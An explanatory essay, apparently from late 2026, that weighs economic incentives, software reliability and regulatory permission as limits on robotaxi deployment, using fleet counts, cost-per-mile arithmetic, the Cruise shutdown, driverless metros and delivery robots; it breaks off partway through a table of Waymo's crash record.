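# Do economic incentives set the pace of self-driving car deployment, and what does that imply for robots?

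## Driverless taxis in late 2026 and the forecasts they missed

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver in the car. By late 2026, people could order one through an app in more than a dozen American cities, and companies ran similar services in China and the Gulf.

Between 2012 and 2019, senior figures at Google, Tesla, General Motors, Lyft and Baidu named years by which driverless cars would be on sale or in everyday use. All those years have passed, and the cars arrived late and in small fleets. People disagree about how much the delay and the current pace are due to the money to be made, the reliability of the technology and permission from governments. Robots that do other physical work may run into the same limits.

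### How the service works

Cameras, radar and usually lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) detect the car's surroundings. Many times a second, driving software identifies objects such as cyclists, parked vans and children at the kerb, predicts where each will be in a few seconds, and calculates how to steer and brake. Developers train the software partly on records of human driving and partly in simulated traffic. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, describes two stages of training in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The first builds basic driving skill. The second uses trial and error in simulation and aims to improve the software beyond what human driving data can teach, especially in rare and dangerous situations.

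Most operators also need a detailed map, which staff make by driving the streets beforehand. In September 2026 Spain's traffic authority licensed WeRide, another Chinese operator, to test its cars, and WeRide then began mapping around Madrid, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

A robotaxi carries passengers only within its service area, the mapped streets and conditions in which the service operates. Service areas grow in patches. In late October 2026 Waymo, the American company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Service areas can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and brought them back gradually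 from the end of July.

Driverless taxis still rely on people for what the industry calls remote assistance. When the software is stuck or unsure, a person elsewhere typically answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps control of the car. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used Waymo's filings with the California regulator to find 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides.

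The car's link to the outside can also fail. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan. One passenger sat on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the car's emergency button brought no useful help. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article from July, traces the failure to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. That explanation is plausible, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had published no cause by early September. A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June would require cars to cope on their own when the connection is unstable.

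Between rides, robotaxis return to depots, where staff charge, clean and repair them. The trips to the depot and to the next rider add empty miles, which a robotaxi drives with no passenger aboard. According to Hubbard, empty miles made up 47.9% of Waymo's driving in California in the third quarter. The company that writes the software does not have to own the depots or the cars. Outside China, WeRide supplies the driving system and remote support, while local partners pay for the fleet and run the rest of the operation. Customers often come through ride-hailing apps such as Uber.

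### Assisted, supervised and driverless

Much confusion about progress comes from lumping together cars that need a human and cars that do not. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the human does all the driving. Level 1 helps with either steering or speed and level 2 with both, while the human watches the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may need the human to take over. At level 4 it needs no human on set streets and in set conditions. A level 5 car, which nobody has built, would drive anywhere a person could.

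Driver assistance, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, is level 1 or 2. In supervised self-driving, the software may handle a whole trip, but a person sits ready to correct it. In a privately owned car this usually still counts as level 2, because the person remains responsible. In a test car or taxi, that person is a safety driver, who watches the software and can take over. Driverless operation means level 4 without a safety driver. A driverless car can look the same from the outside as a supervised one until the software makes a mistake, when nobody is there to correct it.

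By its own figures, WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 driver-assistance and level 3 systems to carmakers by the end of September, but had only a little over 2,300 robotaxis a month later.

Company announcements often leave unclear whether a human was supervising the car. On 3 September 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had passed one million miles of "unsupervised" operation (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) noted that Tesla had not made clear whether this total includes supervised driving. If it does, the two totals are not comparable.

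### Who was operating, and where

Waymo was the largest American operator by a wide margin. According to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, it had 3,500 vehicles in June 2026 and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities. (Axios first printed 1,500 vehicles and 250,000 rides, then corrected both.) At the start of September Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 in the same week, probably because that count was of metropolitan regions. Herger also reproduced Bloomberg estimates that more than 2,100 of Waymo's cars, well over half the fleet, were around San Francisco and Los Angeles. By 30 October Waymo's own map showed 15 cities, with 15 more marked "up next",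 as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

Waymo plans to grow much faster, reaching 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, partly funded by a $5 billion loan (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It had 4,000 in mid-October, so meeting that goal would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

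Tesla's service is younger and smaller. In June it ran fully driverless cars in Austin, Houston and Dallas. By 3 November the company counted eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (闫, 2026), a brief news item that doesn't report how many rides had a person watching. For one week that autumn, Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles nationwide each week. Amazon's Zoox also runs robotaxis in the United States. Axios placed it behind the three big Chinese operators but gave no figures for its fleet or rides.

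Those three operators are Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, and their city counts need the most care. Apollo Go's "footprint" reached 30 cities in October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), but that includes London and Hong Kong, where the cars were only testing. WeRide's count is even looser. 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026) puts it at more than 60 cities in 13 countries. Yet WeRide holds driving permits in only nine countries, and also sells self-driving buses and street sweepers. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) lists just four places outside China where WeRide offers robotaxi rides: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore.

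| Operator | Robotaxis | Cities | What the city count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000, mid-October | 15, 30 October | US cities where it carries riders | DiMauro; Hong |
| Tesla | 69 registered in Texas, June | 8, 3 November | US cities with its ride service; supervised and driverless rides not separated | Axios; 闫 |
| Zoox | no figure | no figure | | Axios |
| Apollo Go | no figure | 30, October | service and test cities worldwide | 杨 |
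| Pony.ai | 2,768, 30 September | 20, target for end of 2026 | cities where it deploys cars, not all open to the public | Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300, 31 October | over 60, 31 July | cities with any of its business | WeRide; 虎嗅网 |

Even an accurate count of cities is a poor measure of a service's size. Apollo Go's cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter everywhere it operates, while Waymo's covered 33.3 million miles (about 53.6 million kilometres) in California alone, over 50% more. Part of that gap arose because Apollo Go's service in Wuhan, its largest driverless zone, was shut in July and only partly back from August.

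### The dates that passed

Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, forecast in 2012 that "ordinary people" would be using fully autonomous cars by 2017, as a sceptical 2019 post by Palisades Hudson, a financial advisory firm, recalled. Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, came closer than most. In October 2017 it announced that it had begun to take the safety driver out of some cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. But the Center for Automotive Research, an American research group, reported in 2019 that these cars used only a small network of quiet, slow streets and still carried a Waymo employee, though not behind the wheel. Waymo then quietly stopped removing safety drivers to concentrate on its pilot taxi service, where every car had one.

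Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, missed several of his forecast dates for self-driving cars in a row. In 2013 he expected Tesla to be making them by 2016, according to *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024). In 2016 Tesla showed a video of a car apparently driving itself, but a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage it. Musk next promised full self-driving for 2017, then for 2019, and said that by 2021 owners could send their Teslas out as robotaxis. In 2019, Waymo was the only company the Center for Automotive Research knew of that had removed the safety driver on open public roads.

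In 2017 General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that the company would deploy an autonomous "commercial fleet at scale" in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise planned to open a taxi service in San Francisco by the end of that year. In July 2019 Cruise announced that it would miss that date, and it did not set a new one.

In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of its rival Uber, promised in 2016 that Uber would do without human drivers by 2020, but the company offloaded its self-driving unit in 2020.

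Wang Jing, a senior vice president at Baidu, predicted in 2015 that the company would offer self-driving cars to Chinese consumers by 2020. Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021, which was not very late, but consumers could only hail a ride within a service area and still could not buy the car.

All of these forecasters needed investors and engineers to believe in a near date, so their dates can't be taken as neutral estimates. But salesmanship alone is unlikely to explain such a large miss, because carmakers and technology companies backed the same dates with their own money. Rinehart cites an estimate that investors had put at least $160 billion into self-driving by late 2022.

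### Money, reliability or permission

The money explanation is that companies expand as fast as the expected profit justifies, and a driverless ride has so far cost too much for what it earns. The reliability explanation is that the software could not drive well enough without a person in the car, and in many places still cannot, so even the prospect of large profits would not have brought the cars much sooner. The permission explanation is that governments caused the delay, because they decide through licences and rules where the cars may go and how many may run.

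Each of these has probably held somebody back somewhere, so asking which one is the binding limit is more useful than arguing over whether they matter. The binding limit is the one holding growth back at a given time, so loosening any other changes little.

In a hypothetical city, the permit allows 500 robotaxis, the operator can pay for 300, and the remote staff can look after only 100 because the software needs help so often. The fleet will be 100 cars, the smallest of the three numbers. Doubling the permit to 1,000 would not change that. If better software let the same staff look after 400 cars, the fleet would grow only to 300, the most the operator can pay for. Because the limiting factor can change over time, an explanation that was right about 2017 can be wrong about 2026.

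If a limit was holding back deployment, deployment should have sped up when that limit loosened. For example, if the number of driverless cars in a state jumps after the state opens its roads, permission was probably what held them back there, but if the number hardly changes, it was not.

In practice, the limits on robotaxi deployment affect one another. Greater reliability lowered costs at Pony.ai, which reported that the insurance premium for each of its newest robotaxis fell 19% on renewal, to about 40% of what a taxi with a driver costs to insure, and credited its safety record. In Wuhan, reliability affected permission. After a breakdown stopped robotaxis there, China suspended new robotaxi authorisations for months and resumed them in July, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. By early August, riders could again hail Apollo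 Go in some of Wuhan's outer districts. Someone looking only at July and August would see permission as the binding limit and miss the breakdown that led to the suspension.

Timing also makes it hard to tell which limit held deployment back. A company may buy cars and hire staff months before an expected approval, or need a year after approval to get the cars built. The clearest evidence therefore comes from cases where only one limit changed, such as when the same company runs the same cars in two places with different rules.

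## The case that economic incentives set the pace

The argument that economic incentives set the pace depends on whether an extra car earns back its cost where the software already works and the law allows it. That incentive is different from the prospect of owning a working robotaxi business, which few people doubt would be worth a fortune. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

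### The prize and the profit on one more car

One incentive is the reward for developing a self-driving system that works, which has been large for about fifteen years. Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported how General Motors saw it. Ride-hailing cost around $3 a mile, most of it for the driver, and accounted for only 1% of miles travelled. Without the driver, the cost would fall to around $1 a mile and, in theory, everyone would travel that way, so most of the reward lay in the other 99% of miles.

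The other incentive is the profit an operator makes from buying one more car and running it in a particular city. This profit can be negative even when the prize is enormous. The prize influences how much investors spend on engineers, while the profit on one more car influences how many cars a company orders once the engineers have succeeded.

Brad Templeton, a consultant to self-driving companies, made a similar distinction between safety and commercial viability in *Big OEMs wouldn't mind a robocar slowdown one bit* (2019). He wrote that after convincing its lawyers and board that the car was safe enough, a developer still had to cover a region big enough to be commercially viable, invest heavily to reach critical mass there, and show that the business worked. One reader replied that Phoenix alone would take more than 10,000 cars and about $1 billion.

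Templeton also doubted that carmakers were eager to enter the robotaxi business. In his view, Google had pushed them into it, they made good money selling ordinary cars, and they would have been happy with more time. If he is right, some of the companies best placed to build robotaxis had the least reason to hurry.

### What one more car has to earn

A simple formula gives the cost of each mile that somebody pays for:

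*Cost per passenger mile = (yearly fixed cost per car ÷ yearly miles + running cost per mile + remote assistance per mile) ÷ share of miles with a passenger*

A car has fixed costs even when parked, such as insurance, depot space and its purchase price spread over its working life. Running costs, such as electricity, tyres and repairs, rise with every mile. The last step divides by the share of miles driven with a passenger because an empty mile costs about as much as one with a passenger but brings in no fare.

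These round numbers are purely illustrative. A car that costs $100,000 and lasts five years costs $20,000 a year, and insurance, depot space and similar expenses add another $20,000. If it drives 50,000 miles a year, these fixed costs come to 80 cents a mile. Running costs add 30 cents and remote assistance 10 cents, for a total of $1.20 per mile driven. If the car has a passenger for 60% of its miles, each mile with a passenger costs $2.00.

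Adding this car is profitable if the operator keeps more than $2.00 per passenger mile after taxes and app fees. At $2.50, the car earns a profit of $15,000 a year on 30,000 passenger miles, and at $1.50 it loses $15,000.

| Illustrative case | Cost per passenger mile |
|---|---|
| Starting example | $2.00 |
| Car costs $50,000 | $1.67 |
| Car costs $150,000 | $2.33 |
| Car drives 30,000 miles a year | $2.89 |
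| Car drives 70,000 miles a year | $1.62 |
| Passenger aboard for 50% of miles | $2.40 |
| Passenger aboard for 80% of miles | $1.50 |
| $50,000 car, 70,000 miles, passenger aboard for 80% | $1.04 |

How much a car is driven matters at least as much as its price. Halving the price saves 33 cents, while driving it 20,000 fewer miles a year adds 89 cents.

This is a problem for an operator that wants to grow, because an additional car usually adds fewer miles than the fleet's average. The first cars in a city serve the busiest streets and hours, and later cars get the remaining demand. Suppose the fleet averages 50,000 miles per car but the next car would add only 30,000. The fleet breaks even at a fare of $2.00 per mile and the next car at $2.89, so at $2.50 the company makes money but has no reason to expand. However, adding cars also makes the fleet more efficient, because each car has a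 shorter trip to its next rider and drives a smaller share of its miles empty.

The company has already paid for the cars it owns and may not get much of that money back. In the starting example, the remaining costs are $1.33 per passenger mile, so at any fare between $1.33 and $2.00, a sensible operator would keep its cars running but buy no more.

A human-driven taxi is the easier competitor to beat. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a paper on planning public transport, puts an American taxi driver's wage at $1.39 per mile driven and the cost of an average new vehicle at 82 cents per mile. Removing the driver saves money if the driver's replacements, from sensors to remote staff, cost less than $1.39 a mile. The starting example easily meets that condition, but a young fleet might not. With the other assumptions unchanged, a $200,000 car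 that drives only 20,000 miles a year, has a passenger for half of them and needs 70 cents of remote help per mile would cost $8 per passenger mile.

The private car is much harder to beat, because its driver is unpaid. Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, examined what robotaxis would need to compete on cost. In early results covered by Axios, they estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, mainly because taxis are in use only about half the time, less than carmakers had assumed for robotaxis. Remote supervision added $211,662 a year, according to The Drive's *MIT paper tackles the challenging economics of autonomous taxis*, and they found that expanding the fleet beyond about ten cars brought no further savings.

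That last result now looks too pessimistic, since Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about four times per hundred rides. The point about use has held up better, since nearly half of Waymo's miles there are empty. In the table, only the final row comes near General Motors' $1 figure, and only by combining a cheap car, long hours and few empty miles.

Launching a robotaxi service in a new city brings further costs before the first fare. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) cites the high fixed cost of vehicles and digital infrastructure. It also predicts that robotaxis, human-driven taxis and private cars will share the roads for some time.

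### Trains that could drive themselves

If working automation can sit unused because it pays badly, there should be examples outside the car industry. Trains are a good place to look because they run on fixed tracks, and metro tracks rarely carry other traffic.

Driverless metros have run since 1981. At the end of 2023 they made up only 11% of the world's metro length, up from 6% ten years earlier, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). Growth has picked up lately, mostly in Asia, and the driverless length rose by 75% between 2020 and 2023.

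London considered making its Underground driverless and decided against it. A leaked paper from the city's transport authority, Transport for London, put the capital cost at over £7 billion. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* reports that London would have been £5.6 billion worse off, even after extra revenue and lower running costs. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, later said that conversion would make sense only alongside new trains, signalling and platform doors, according to CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved*. Paris has converted old lines, but Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall* reports that officials there told their London counterparts they could not have justified the kind of retrofit London was considering.

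The financial case for automation looks stronger when it is part of a larger investment. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency*, a study of 23 metro lines, found that driverless operation could cut staff by 30% to 70%. Driverless lines cost more to build, but two metros estimated an annual return of 10% to 15%.

Retrofit costs can't be the whole explanation, though. Between 2013 and 2023 the world's metros grew by about 9,500 kilometres and driverless lines by only about 1,600, so most new track opened with staff on the trains even though there was no old line to convert. Low wages may account for some of that. Unions have also opposed driverless trains, in London and elsewhere, and a public metro with no competitor can ignore a saving that a private rival would take.

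The mining company Rio Tinto had a stronger reason to automate. Its iron ore trains run through a remote part of Western Australia, and moving drivers to and from trains mid-journey took almost 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year, according to *Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*. The company spent $940 million automating a network with about 200 locomotives, according to its *World first autonomous trains deployed*. That is roughly $4.7 million per locomotive. Even so, the work took more than ten years, which suggests a good business case does not remove the engineering delay.

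Trains show that working automation can take decades to be adopted when it saves little. But removing the driver saves far more per passenger in a taxi than in a train, because a train driver's wage is divided among hundreds of passengers and a taxi driver's among one or two.

### Starship's delivery robots

Starship Technologies' sidewalk robots are closer to robotaxis, because they work among the public and a private company decides how many to build. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses them with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots. Six years earlier, Lee had gone to George Mason University to see the robots, which are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are not everywhere.

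Lee doesn't know exactly why, but thinks the likely causes are the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin margins. Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough.

By April 2026 Starship had more than 3,000 robots and had made 10 million deliveries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026). That is a real business, but small for a company founded in 2014.

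Rough arithmetic shows how thin the margins can be. At Ohio State University, 125 robots from a rival, Avride, made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). That is about 1,900 per robot. *CostNav* (2025), a test that scores delivery-robot software by the money it would make or lose, uses a campus delivery fee of $3.49 and hardware prices that add up to $13,000 per robot. At that fee, an Ohio State robot would bring in about $6,600 a year, so the hardware alone would take about two years to pay off. Restaurants or universities may pay extra, but the operator also has to cover repairs and staff.

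Remote help is especially costly when the delivery fee is small. *CostNav* assumes that 80% of deliveries need it. If, for illustration, each of those took five minutes of a $20-an-hour operator's time, help would cost an average of $1.33 per delivery, out of an average fee of $3.49.

In 2026 Starship Technologies announced a move away from campuses and into grocery delivery, where it says a robot delivery costs $3 to $4 less than one by courier. The move fits the economic explanation, because the company is sending its robots where they earn most. But Starship also said that it could "now" operate reliably at scale in open urban environments, which implies that it could not before. Limited reliability may have kept it on campuses despite the poor margins there.

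The example shows a weakness in the economic explanation. Breakdowns and calls for help cost money, so almost any reliability problem can also be described as a money problem. The economic explanation is distinct from a reliability explanation only where a higher price would soon have led companies to deploy more machines of the same quality. That was probably true of Starship on campus, since its robots were already delivering lunch when Lee first saw them.

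### Cruise, Uber and Argo AI

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 for $1 billion, when it had fewer than 50 staff. Cruise peaked at 4,000 employees and was the first company to charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*).

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, braked hard and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had tracked the woman correctly before the impact but then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed to the attempt to pull over, as the car was already in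 the outermost lane and had nowhere to go.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met officials that day, and accounts of what it showed them differ. In its suspension order, the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2023) wrote that Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped and that the department learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise published a review by a law firm, which found that staff played or tried to play the full video at their meetings with officials, but that a bad internet connection probably disrupted playback in three of them. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. It found no proof of an intent to deceive, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

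On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver because, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but it then chose to halt all its driving nationwide, including cars with a human at the wheel. Cruise recalled the software in November, and the chief executive and much of the senior staff left.

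General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, after saying for more than a year that they would return. GM (2024) blamed the "considerable time and resources" needed to scale the business and an increasingly competitive market, and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for the cars it sells. According to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*, finance chief Paul Jacobson told investors that the company had talked to possible outside backers, and that a robotaxi business would need a lot more capital beyond the $10 billion already invested. Cruise had brought in less than $500 million since 2016, against operating losses of more than $10 billion, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

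Each of the three explanations accounts for part of this. A software error caused the dragging, the loss of a permit took the driverless cars off California's streets, and General Motors' unwillingness to pay ended the business. After 24 October, the lack of a permit was clearly what kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road in California, but Cruise had lost it largely through its own conduct, and Waymo went on carrying passengers under the same regulator. Outside California, Cruise itself chose to stop running its driverless cars.

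Permission explains much less by December 2024. Cruise had new managers and a plan to restart, and if it had lacked only a permit, General Motors could have waited for one. But General Motors declined to pay for the expansion that would have followed. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) quotes its chief executive, Mary Barra, telling analysts "it's quite a bit of capital". The potential reward was as large as ever, but General Motors was less likely to win it because Waymo was ahead.

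The Cruise case should be treated with some caution, because the company had a reason to emphasize capital over its software after one of its cars dragged someone down a street. More reliable software would also have reduced Cruise's spending and let it return to service sooner. The case is good evidence that money decided whether Cruise survived, but weaker evidence that money set the pace for robotaxis in general, since Waymo kept expanding.

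Two earlier exits were similar. One of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later while it was trying to become profitable. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. By the end of 2024, Mathews noted, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, alongside Alphabet, Amazon and several Chinese companies. That fits Templeton's suspicion that carmakers never much wanted robotaxis to succeed, but the explanation could also be simpler: Waymo had better software and Alphabet had more cash.

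### Why so much money bought so little speed

The main objection to the view that economic incentives set the pace is that so much investment should then have led to wider deployment. By the estimate mentioned earlier, investors had put at least $160 billion into self-driving by late 2022, when driverless taxis ran in only a few cities.

*Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, an essay by a roboticist who had left the self-driving industry, offers a rival account. It argues that engineers could never write rules for every situation on the road, and that progress came from software that learns, once developers had enough driving data and computing power to train it. Waymo, for example, had driven over 20 billion miles in simulation and over 20 million on real roads. The roboticist had guessed on leaving the industry that self-driving cars would arrive in the mid-2020s, and felt vindicated when they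 did. If this account is right, a bigger budget in 2015 would mostly have paid for more hand-written rules.

The two incentives provide only a partial answer, because the objection still holds for the years before the software could drive alone. Most of the $160 billion was spent in pursuit of the prize, and the research it paid for still took well over a decade. A shortage of reward was therefore probably not what held the research back, and doubling the prize would have changed little.

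The profit on each additional car can still set the pace of deployment, however much a company spends on driving software. That spending does little to reduce the miles a car drives without passengers, and it doesn't pay the people who clean and charge the car. These costs start to limit growth only once the software works, and by then the company may have spent billions and still lose money on every car it adds.

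Operators are adding cars anyway. Waymo plans to go from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, and Pony.ai is expanding although it has yet to make a profit. Companies may accept a loss on today's cars because they expect later ones to be cheaper and carry more passengers, or because they want to be established in a city before rivals arrive. If so, their backers are paying for cars as well as research in the hope of later profits, and growth depends on how long they are willing to cover the losses. General Motors stopped after spending $10 billion, while Alphabet has continued.

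If the profit on one more car now limits fleet size, operators should order many more cars when vehicles get cheaper, even if the software and permits stay the same. They should also expand first where fares are high and trips are close together. If operators are instead waiting for better software or permission, a cheaper vehicle would reduce their losses without putting many more cars on the road.

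## The case that reliability sets the pace

Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

Karpathy made this case in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that self-driving took so long because a demonstration is much easier to build than a product. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. But a demonstration only has to work once, on a route the developer picks, while a taxi has to work for whoever orders it. Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does serious harm. A music app that picks the wrong song one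 time in ten is still worth having, but nobody would accept a car that got one junction in ten wrong.

### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, from 100,000 per million attempts at one nine to 10,000 at two and 1,000 at three.

Karpathy claims that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, and the next nine takes as much again, so a team at 99% may look closer to finished than it is. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more to go.

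A demonstration reveals very little about the later nines of reliability. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. It would complete 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without one. Waymo's cars now drive roughly 50 million miles a quarter. Over that distance, a fleet with the supposed error rate would make 50,000 serious mistakes.

Someone dies on American roads about once in every 92 million miles driven, so human drivers avoid deaths with almost eight nines of reliability per mile. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, a car starting at one nine would need roughly 12 to 17 years to match them. The industry has taken about that long, but the match is weak evidence that reliability sets the pace. Karpathy didn't specify whether his nines were per mile, per trip or per difficult moment, and "the same amount of work" is an engineer's impression that nobody has measured.

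He may even be too optimistic, because rare failures are harder to find. To see ten examples of a mistake, a team needs about 100,000 miles of driving if the mistake happens every 10,000 miles, and about ten million if it happens every million. Each nine can plausibly take the same amount of work only if the fleet, or a good simulator, supplies ten times as much driving as for the last one.

Patel suggested that newcomers might face an easier task. Developers spent much of the lost decade teaching cars to recognise what they saw and cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes, and general AI models can now do some of this. Karpathy only partly agreed, because those models still have many gaps.

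In the same interview, however, Karpathy said there were few Waymo cars because they were "not economical". He cited operating, maintenance and capital costs, and expected making the business pay to be "a slog". He also suspected that remote staff did more than passengers realised, though he said he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. He thinks Tesla's approach will scale better, which may influence his view of Waymo's costs. Still, the best-known advocate of the reliability explanation uses it for the years before the cars worked and gives economic reasons for what came afterwards.

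### How many miles prove a car safe

Once a developer has made its cars reliable enough, it still has to show that they are. Showing this for deaths takes a very long time, because human drivers kill so few people per mile.

If a car has a fatal crash rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is about *e*^(−*rn*). When *rn* equals 3, that chance is about 5%. A fleet with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. This gives a simple rule:

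*With no fatal crash in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is about 3/n.*

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. If the cars have one fatal crash in that distance, whoever caused it, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

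Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars' death rate is probably no higher than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet about as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with around 96 deaths expected, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%.

| Fleet | Time to drive 275 million miles | Time to drive 8.8 billion miles |
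|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles a month | 23 years | over 700 years |
| 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (Kalra and Paddock) | 12.5 years | about 400 years |
| 50 million miles a quarter | about 17 months | 44 years |

A company can therefore gather evidence faster by spending more. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each driving as much as its cars do now, they would cover 275 million miles in about three months. At the illustrative $1.20 per mile used earlier, that would cost $330 million, a small sum beside the $10 billion that General Motors put into Cruise. A larger fleet also runs into rare situations sooner, so engineers can start working on them sooner. A company with more cash can get through the late nines faster, and to that extent the reliability and economic explanations are the same.

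But the company has to put the large fleet on the road before it has the evidence. Testing with safety drivers only partly solves this, because the drivers prevent many of the crashes that the test is supposed to count. Developers then have to work out what the software would have done if the driver had not stepped in. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods.

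Simulation is one such method. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company testing its own software in its own simulator, which is weaker evidence than driving on real roads.

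Developers can also count injuries, which are far more common than deaths. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, under four million miles without a reported injury are enough, which a fleet driving a million miles a month would cover in about four months. Most evidence on robotaxi safety comes from injuries and less serious crashes, and the hope is that deaths fall along with them.

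### Waymo's crash record

Waymo itself publishes the largest comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and weights the human figures towards the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

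| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
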